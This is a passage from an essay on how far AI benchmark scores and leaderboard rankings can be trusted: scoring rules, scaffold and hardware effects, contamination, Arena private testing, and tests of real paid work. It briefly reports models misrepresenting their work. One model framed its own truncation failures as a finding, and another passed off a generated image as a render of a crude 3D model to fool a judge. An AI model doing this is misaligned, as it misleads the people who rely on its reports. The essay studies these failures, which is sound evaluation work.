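| 16,000 | 1 | 3 (capped from 4) |

The score is logarithmic, so each doubling earns the same credit. Otherwise, a few contests with enormous scores would decide the ranking. When Dong and colleagues tried a proportional score, 79% of the credit came from 5% of the tasks.

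On the real ALE-Bench data, five models beat the median human on 39 of the 40 problems, so pass/fail scoring put the top ten models in one tier. The graded score split them into three tiers, as the contest's own scoring does. Raising the pass mark from the median human to the contest winner split newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every problem.

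Graded scoring has limited use. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 have a measurement to grade, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the leaders, and did so slightly better than graded scoring.

### Formatting, hardware and scaffolds

Running more tasks reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for a setting that favours one model throughout the test. Su and colleagues could put any of three small models first by changing the separator between worked examples. The separator also affected GPT-4o, a much larger model, which scored 78.6% on MMLU with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?", though its average over all 30 symbols was 69.3%. Naming the separator in the instructions helped, raising one model's score by 14.2 points.

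The models in that study date from 2024, but newer ones still react to small changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors in the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by about 2%, enough to reorder a leaderboard. Ordinary changes in wording matter less. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with generic and more specific versions of its instructions. The typical model's score changed by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models' scores. Some models in the middle of the table moved several places because their scores were so close, but strong models still scored above weak ones.

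Agents' test scores also depend on the computer they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that the same Claude model with the same scaffold scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited memory and processing power than with strict limits. On one task, some models start by installing large software libraries, which exhausts a small computer's memory before they write any code, while others write a compact solution. The hardware therefore affects which model wins. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0.

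Scaffolds can change scores even more. Liu and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds ran it. That range of 29.8 points is more than three times the 8.8-point gap between the first and thirtieth entries. The teams behind the scaffolds also differed in effort and skill, so the scaffold alone may not explain the whole range.

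### A range of ranks for each model

A leaderboard could publish this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds the range by comparing models in pairs. If 2 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 9 are significantly worse, its rank is between third and sixth. The method also corrects for the large number of comparisons, since some would look significant by chance. A leaderboard can also require a minimum gap, such as 2 points, so that models aren't ranked apart because of differences too small to matter in practice.

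The width of the range depends on whether the reader wants to compare models only on the test's own questions or on other subjects too. Neuhof and Benjamini used the results of 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 versions of the instructions. When they considered only those questions, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the subjects as a sample from all possible subjects, the ranges overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. A clear lead on the test's questions therefore may not hold on a subject that the test leaves out.

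In a companion paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) warn against computing these ranges with an ordinary bootstrap. In simulations with tied models, the bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges built from pairwise tests. Ties are also why Xu and colleagues use smaller draws.

### What a two-point lead means

These problems cast doubt on the order within a shortlist, but not on the broad order of a leaderboard. The Terminal-Bench repairs moved scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. *AI Cartography* (2026) adjusted an overall leaderboard for noise and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with the original. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Even within the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified, 194 of the 435 possible pairs differ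 significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons, and 41 still do afterward.

A two-point lead on 500 tasks is weak evidence that the leader is better. With 60 disagreements, as in the earlier example, and no other information, the chance that the leader is truly better on tasks of that kind is about 90%. That figure applies to two models picked in advance, and it is lower when the leader is the highest of dozens of entries. It is lower still if the two models ran on different hardware or in different scaffolds. Anthropic advises scepticism about any gap under 3 points until the settings are known to match.

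If the two models cost the same, choosing the leader is still reasonable, because the evidence favors it and a mistake would do little harm. A two-point lead is a poor reason to pay twice as much or to switch suppliers. Larger gaps on small tests need the same care. GPT-6 Astra's 7-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf comes from 100 tasks. With one attempt at each task, that lead could be due to chance if their results differed on 13 or more tasks. Repeated attempts would reduce that uncertainty.

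## Do high scores carry over to real work?

Adding more tasks can't remove errors caused by hardware and scaffolds, and it can't remove some other errors either. A model may have memorized the answers, or its developer may have tried many versions and published the best one. The tasks may also leave out work that is hard to grade, which can be what an employer cares about.

### Answers the model has already seen

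Most public benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers, so a model may have seen a question in training and recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Something similar can happen during a test. The panel models in the Fusion test came across the grading rubric online.

One way to measure contamination is to test models on new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the school mathematics test, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They collected about a thousand new problems that matched the old ones in style and difficulty. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while many of the strongest models did about as well on both. The models most likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to lose the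 most accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. Because only some developers' models lost accuracy, contamination had affected the ranking as well as the scores.

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects, so the correct fix for every task has been online for years. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the task description, for some of the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* repeats that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured coding ability, though it doesn't estimate how many points memorization adds to scores.

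To check for prior knowledge in another way, Epoch AI tested models on both Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old, and its sequel, which came out this year. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that relied only on memory would have done badly at the new game.

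### The best of many private versions

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard where visitors type a request and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The votes give each model an Elo rating. Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4, and that developers could publish their best result and keep the others private.

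Choosing the best-scoring version of a model before publishing its result tends to inflate its rating, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of one model, and each copy gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Each copy's win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000), or 0.9 percentage points, which is worth about 6 rating points. The best of the 27 results is on average two standard errors above the true value, so the developer could publish a rating about 13 points too high. This error is small, since a model with a 13-point lead wins only 52% of its comparisons.

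In its reply, Arena gave a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It added that this bonus shrinks as new votes arrive after release, that its private testing policy was public, and that any developer could test models privately.

Luck is only part of the advantage, though, because private versions usually differ and the votes show developers what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open models together had received about 30%. When the researchers trained a model with a larger share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an AI model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

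Llama 4 is the clearest case of a developer tuning a model for the voters. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and this version ranked second in April 2025. The version that people could download later ranked about 32nd. New votes would not have closed that gap, because voters preferred the tuned version.

Arena tightened its rules after this, and in May 2025 it began adjusting its standard ratings for the length and formatting of answers, which voters tend to reward. It continued to allow private testing, which does customers little harm if the developer then sells the version that won. But a high rating may still reflect a pleasant style more than correct work.

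### Code that passes the tests

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can grade, because automatic grading is consistent and takes little effort. SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests. Maintainers also read the code, and they may reject a passing fix because it is hard to follow or breaks something the tests don't cover.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to judge 296 AI-written fixes for their own projects. The fixes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR mixed in 47 original human-written fixes without telling the maintainers which were which. The projects had accepted all 47, but METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each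 model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 points lower than on the automatic tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. The stricter automatic tests described earlier rejected about a fifth, though on a different set of fixes, which suggests that better tests alone would miss many of the maintainers' objections.

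Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 wrote code of noticeably lower quality than the Claude models. It passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, so their automatic scores didn't reflect this difference.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Acceptance by maintainers also appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but the gap shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR included only the models that had led the field.

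OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. A screening program flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. A team of AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them to be broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require details that the task never mentions, while others check so little that incomplete work passes.

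The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score means passing 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some of those were easy because the tests check too little. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or remembered the project's fix. Fugu-Ultra's 4.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 in software repair comes from this benchmark, so it is weaker evidence for orchestration than it first appeared.

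### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart describe the first round, from October 2026, in which six models each got 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help. Graders checked the work by hand against the criteria Epoch AI applies to its employees.

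Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria, the highest score. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task, but at 65% a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch AI's charts as examples but still drew one that was too crowded to read.

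The November round tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a combined system may choose worse answers if one of its models judges a set that includes its own.

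The 17-point gap is large, but the October round had only 11 tasks, so the average is imprecise. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average is about 17 points, and Fable 5.2's lead could just about be luck. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the margin would be 10 and the lead would be clear. One attempt per task is also too few to measure how much a model's work varies from one day to the next.

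The lack of any passes is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model that could meet the standard on a quarter of such tasks would still fail all 11 about one time in 24. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing such tasks, the remaining ones will always be ones that models fail. The result is good evidence that leading models can't yet do several kinds of work unaided at one research organisation, but weak evidence of what share of all office work they could do.

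### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers many more jobs. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Another expert from the same occupation compares the model's work with the professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is judged as good or better. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

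The Remote Labor Index gives a very different picture. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs built it from 240 freelance projects, including 3D design, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators then decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The latest figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

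| Model | Projects done as well as the professional | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 1.25% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 7 | 2.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

GPT-5.2 matched or beat a professional in 71% of GDPval comparisons and on 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests measure whether the AI's work is as good as a person's, but the tasks are very different. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or slides, and the model gets the files it needs at the start. Many of the freelance projects require design, video or audio software, which models still operate poorly. GDPval is therefore more useful to someone who wants help with written reports, and the Remote Labor Index to someone who commissions animations.

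Fable 5 succeeded on 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, a lead that is unlikely to be luck. Even if the two had succeeded on entirely different projects, 58 in total, a lead of more than 15 would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. Opus 4.8's lead of five projects over GPT-5.5 could easily be chance.

The rise from 4.2% to 15.8% reflects both better models and a better set-up. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. It also added a critic, a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. This is a small combined system whose agents have different roles. The organisation says it improves results but gives no figure for the gain. These results don't show how much of the rise would remain if every model had the same set-up.

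The organisation also tried replacing its human evaluators with a judge model. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate matched the human rate on four earlier models, about 3%, then used it on two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figures. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to make the attractive picture that supposedly showed it. A judge can't detect this mismatch without opening the 3D file. The judge's ranking of the models still agreed closely with the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

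GDPval's automated grader has a milder version of the same problem. It agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another, and OpenAI says the grader can't fully replace them. Artificial Analysis uses a judge model in its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, and METR suspects that its findings on code apply there too. On this evidence, a judge model is more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how much of their work a client would accept.

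Two commercial tests also use professional tasks. The *APEX Benchmarks* from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to create data for AI developers, include APEX-Agents, which gives models several hours' worth of investment banking, corporate law or consulting work to do with Google's office software. GDPx, from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that a test of the leading models should concentrate on fields where those models are worth their price. That focus suits a chip designer, but it leaves out much of what most office workers do.

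### How far the rankings agree

If these tests ranked models in the same order as an ordinary leaderboard, a buyer could rely on the leaderboard's ranking even though its scores are inflated. The results so far allow only a rough comparison of the two rankings.

| Test of work | Result | The same models on a general index |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3%, GPT-5.5 6.3% | Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any other lab's model (Artificial Analysis) |
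| Epoch AI's tasks, October | Fable 5.1 65%, GPT-6 Astra 65% | 166 and 169 (Epoch AI) |
| Epoch AI's tasks, November | Fable 5.2 82%, GPT-6.2 Astra 65% | Roughly tied (Epoch AI) |
| APEX-Agents | Opus 5.5 73.5%, Fable 5.1 68.6% | 169 and 166 (Epoch AI) |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra first | Roughly tied with Fable 5.2 (Epoch AI) |

The general indices predicted Fable 5's lead on freelance work and the tie in Epoch AI's October round, but not the 17-point gap in November. Tests of work also rank the top models differently. GDPx puts GPT-6.2 Astra first, while Epoch AI's tasks put Fable 5.2 well ahead of it. The two tests cover mostly different subjects, so both results may be right. Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's cheaper line of models, leads APEX-Agents at 75.5%. Its margin of error of 4.7 points overlaps with that of Opus 5.5, so a customer who does that kind of work would have a good reason to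 try the cheaper model first.

Nobody appears to have published a rank correlation between models' scores on a general index and their scores on a human-graded test of work. With six models, as in Epoch AI's study, such a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A useful estimate would need dozens of models, each with human-graded work. The closest available evidence is that Epoch AI's index explained 85% of the variation in the length of tasks that models can finish.

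The Remote Labor Index weakens the evidence from measures of task length, which assume that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. On its freelance projects, the models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects took people longer. The models failed at some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety notes that the assumption holds in fields such as coding. An index that predicts task length well may therefore predict success in software better than success in paid work generally.

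Combined systems have had even less testing of this kind. Fusion's results come from a judge model applying a rubric, and Fugu's come mostly from answer keys and automatic tests. Neither OpenRouter nor Sakana AI has shown that clients or employers would accept a combined system's work more often than the best single model's.

### Why benchmarks still deserve some trust

In defense of benchmarks, practical results have risen along with scores. Successive generations of Claude Opus, and then Fable 5, did better on the freelance projects as well as on ordinary benchmarks. METR, which found the large gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, says that benchmarks carry useful information and that people can use them to compare models.

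The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. An ordinary benchmark would also have ranked Fable 5 first. However, this is one task in one field, and the two models are far enough apart that almost any test would separate them. The result supports using benchmarks to tell one generation of models from the next, but it doesn't show whether they can separate two rivals released in the same month.

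METR's earlier work is a reason to be cautious about the size of such gains. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models were already solving 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A company can't predict how much time a model will save from its ranking, even if the ranking is reliable.

Tests of real work also have faults that automatic tests don't. People disagree about quality: METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human fixes that their projects had already accepted. The tests are small and go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so the problem is likely to grow.

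Tests on real projects are also expensive. The Center for AI Safety allows up to $50 of computing for each project, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher price. Over 240 projects, that comes to at most $12,000 for most models and $36,000 for Fable 5, excluding human evaluation. Running each project three times would cost up to $108,000 for Fable 5 and give the evaluators three times as much work to inspect.

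## How many tasks does a test need, and how varied?

Grading models on real projects can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so test designers can afford few tasks and have to choose them well. They can add more tasks of the same kind or new kinds of task. Another hundred bug fixes would make a bug-fixing score more precise, but they wouldn't show how a model handles tax returns or travel bookings.

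### More of the same, or more kinds

Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. The rest comes from luck, such as which tasks the designers chose. If reliability is high, a similar new test would rank the models in much the same order.

Suppose a model's result on a task depends on its general ability, on how well the benchmark happens to suit it, and on how well that single task happens to suit it. Each of these varies from model to model, and its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In this invented example, the variance is 1 for ability, 1 for benchmark luck and 4 for task luck. Averaging over ten benchmarks divides the benchmark luck by ten, and averaging over 200 tasks divides the task luck by 200. Ignoring scaffolds,

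reliability = 1 / (1 + 1/benchmarks + 4/tasks)

| Test | Benchmark luck | Task luck | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark of 200 tasks | 1 | 0.02 | 0.495 |
| One benchmark of 2,000 tasks | 1 | 0.002 | 0.4995 |
| Ten benchmarks of 20 tasks each | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.893 |

The 1,800 extra tasks in the second row raise reliability by less than 0.005, and no number of tasks on that one benchmark could raise it above 0.5. Spreading the original 200 tasks over ten benchmarks nearly doubles reliability. If ability and luck both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the more able one 75% of the time on the first test and 89% on the third.

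These figures apply to someone who wants a model for all sorts of work. For someone who only fixes bugs, a model's skill at bug-fixing benchmarks is part of what they want, so it counts as a lasting difference. The reliability of 200 bug fixes is then (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 0.02), or 0.990. The third test has only 20 bug fixes, so its reliability for this person would be 2 / 2.2, or 0.909. More variety therefore helps only when the reader's work is varied.

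### How reliable agent benchmarks are

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated these variances from real results. They used 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers web browsing, programming, science and customer service, and the other 13 from a collection called the Harbor Index. Agents need a scaffold, so the researchers included it in the calculation. For a single benchmark,

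reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *R*/(*t* × *s*))

Here *M* is the variance between models, *T* is the variance in how well tasks suit particular models, *S* is the variance in how well scaffolds suit particular models, and *R* is the remaining variance. The test has *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. The formula leaves out any benefit a scaffold gives every model equally, because it doesn't change their order.

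On the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for whole systems (a model in a particular scaffold) but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. As in the bug-fixing example, the figures differ because a model's score depends partly on how well it suits the scaffold. That match matters to someone who will use the same scaffold, but it adds noise for someone who will use the model in another.

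Adding tasks shrinks *T*/*t* and *R*/(*t* × *s*) towards zero but leaves *S*/*s* unchanged, so reliability can't rise above *M* / (*M* + *S*/*s*). Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would add at most about 0.10 to reliability on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of website use that already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

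Variety helped much more. With the same total number of tasks, one benchmark has a projected reliability of about 0.44, and all nine together have 0.75. The gain is smaller than in the invented example, partly because adding benchmarks doesn't average out the match between model and scaffold.

Spreading tasks across benchmarks also saves money. Running the nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each, or 126 in all, would cost $8,144 and still reach a reliability of about 0.71.

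The researchers checked their ability estimates against four benchmarks they had left out. The estimates put about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as those benchmarks did, compared with about 73% for a plain average of the nine scores. Three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

The reliability figures are rough because each of the nine benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, and most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were missing. A separate study of safety tests, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), estimated a reliability of 0.25 for four scaffolds and four benchmarks, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell a worthless ranking from a good one. Doubling the scaffolds and tripling the benchmarks would raise the estimate to only 0.51.

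### When the scaffold changes the winner

Hardy and colleagues also measured how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree under two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce published research.

In the largest direct test of this, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each percentage below comes from nine attempts at each task.

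| Scaffold | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 60.6 | 54.6 |
| Hermes | 64.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 60.6 | 61.1 |
| OpenClaw | 62.4 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude Code | 55.4 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 54.1 |
| Codex | 64.7 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 63.7 |
| Average | 62.5 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 58.7 |

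GPT-6 Astra comes first in two scaffolds, Claude Fable 5.2 in two and GPT-6.1 Sol in one. Gemini 4 Carbon is last of the five in Pi and second in Codex. Leads of a point or two on 100 tasks are probably noise, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both drop seven points or more in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, and that is harder to explain as noise.

For these five models, the typical gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 9.6 points, while the typical gap between the best and worst model in one scaffold was 7.9. Across the 18 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the corresponding gaps were 8.3 points between scaffolds and 47.9 between models. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the scaffolds, but it finished in the middle of the five, so there is no sign that they favoured it.

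Other studies also found that the model matters more when the models differ widely. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that changing the model shifted scores about five times as much as changing the scaffold, across eight models ranging from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. A good scaffold won't make a weak model strong, but among the leading models the scaffold can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of the paper's hardest tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 19.5% in a plainer one.

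Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that results on individual tasks depend more on the scaffold than on the model. A single leaderboard total can't show this, but it matters to someone who needs a particular task done.

### Turning many results into one rank

A leaderboard that covers many kinds of task needs a rule for combining the results. Most average the scores, but some use the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. The two rules can rank models differently, and they differ in how easily a developer can cheat.

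Suppose three invented models have scores on five subjects:

| | Subjects 1 to 4 (each) | Subject 5 | Average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 72 | 90% |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 62 | 40% |
| Model C | 60 | 50 | 58 | 20% |

B's developer trains it on the questions for subject 5, and its score there rises from 30 to 100. B's average rises to 76, ahead of A's. Its win rate rises only to 60%, because first place on a subject earns the same credit however large the lead. A still leads on win rate with 80%, and B would have to train on three of the five subjects to overtake it.

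In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects each of 22 models would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a subject raises a model's score on it to 100%. They adapted their method from research on bribery in elections, treating subjects as voters and models as candidates. The table gives the median number of subjects and the result for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with scores for 4,507 models.

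| Rule | MMLU, of 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under pairwise majority, one model ranks above another if it does at least as well on half of the tasks or more. The assumption about training makes cheating look easier than it is, since training on leaked questions rarely produces perfect scores and may harm a model's other abilities. The median also hides how easily some models could reach the top of a leaderboard. With averaged scores, 14% of the models could take first place on MMLU by training on five subjects or fewer.

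Mean win rate has two drawbacks of its own. It depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, a problem that Zhang and Hardt found gets worse as tasks become more varied. It also gives a tiny lead the same weight as a huge one. HELM, Stanford's collection of tests, began with win rates because its tests used different scales that couldn't sensibly be averaged. In 2025, HELM's new Capabilities leaderboard switched to average scores because of these two drawbacks. Pairwise majority doesn't depend on the other models, but it can produce a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. No such cycle occurred at the top of either leaderboard in the study.

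The best rule depends on the purpose. A buyer who trusts the developers and cares how large a lead is should prefer averages. A buyer who suspects that some models have trained on the test has a reason to look at win rates too.

### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

All of these rules summarize results on tasks the models have already done, but a buyer wants to know how a model will rank on a task that isn't in the test. To predict that, Neuhof and Benjamini first compare models in pairs to get the range of ranks each model could have on each task. For each model, they then sort the best ranks from these ranges and, separately, the worst ranks, and cut off a fixed share at the extreme end of each list.

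They tried this with 15 models on MMLU, predicting from 47 subjects and checking on the other ten. For each model, the predicted range ran from the 12th-best of its 47 best-case ranks to the 12th-worst of its 47 worst-case ranks. Such ranges contain the model's true rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time. For a 90% guarantee, the method would have to use the most extreme value at each end, so a model that came near the top on one subject and near the bottom on another would get a range too wide to be useful. Only one model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had a consistent rank across subjects.

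The reason a range is wide also matters. TabArena compares programs that make predictions from tables of data, and two of its leading programs, CatBoost and RealMLP, have the same predicted range. CatBoost's range is wide because its rank is uncertain on most datasets. RealMLP's rank is clear on some datasets and uncertain on others, and it is clearer when the task is to predict a number, such as a price. Someone with a new dataset of that type therefore has a reason to choose RealMLP that the predicted range doesn't show.

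The guarantee holds only if the new task comes from the same mixture as the old ones. A company's own tasks may not, and you can't check that from the old tasks alone.

### What large collections have found

In 2022, some 450 researchers contributed 204 tasks to BIG-bench, on subjects from linguistics and biology to social bias. This range made it possible to see that models improve smoothly with size on tasks that depend on knowledge, but often improve suddenly on tasks with several steps. HELM, also from 2022, tested 30 models under the same conditions. Before that, the average model had results on only about 18% of HELM's core tests, so nobody could compare most models directly.

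The newer collections consist of tasks for agents. Shi and colleagues converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 of them, which cost more than $300,000. The best models already score above 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks. Most of the variation in scores followed one shared factor, as in the studies of ordinary benchmarks. The researchers picked 12 benchmarks such that each of the other 42 ranked the models similarly to at least one of the 12, with a rank correlation of at least 0.7. Benchmarks on specialised work, such as financial analysis and laboratory biology, were the hardest to predict from the others.

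Testing on a broad set of tasks also exposed bad ones. When people reviewed the hardest tasks, they rejected about a third as broken. In four tasks from the Gaia2 benchmark, the agent had to wait for simulated events that never happened, so every attempt ran out of time.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built 1,490 tasks with more than 250 professionals for *Agents' Last Exam*. They used the US government's classification of occupations to divide computer-based work into 55 fields, and found that 16 earlier benchmarks together missed 13 of them. GPT-5.5 in Codex solves 82% of Terminal-Bench but solved 23% of the 105 new tasks that need only a command line. The new tasks are longer and harder, so the drop doesn't prove that Terminal-Bench is a poor guide to other work. Both sets of tasks could still rank models similarly.

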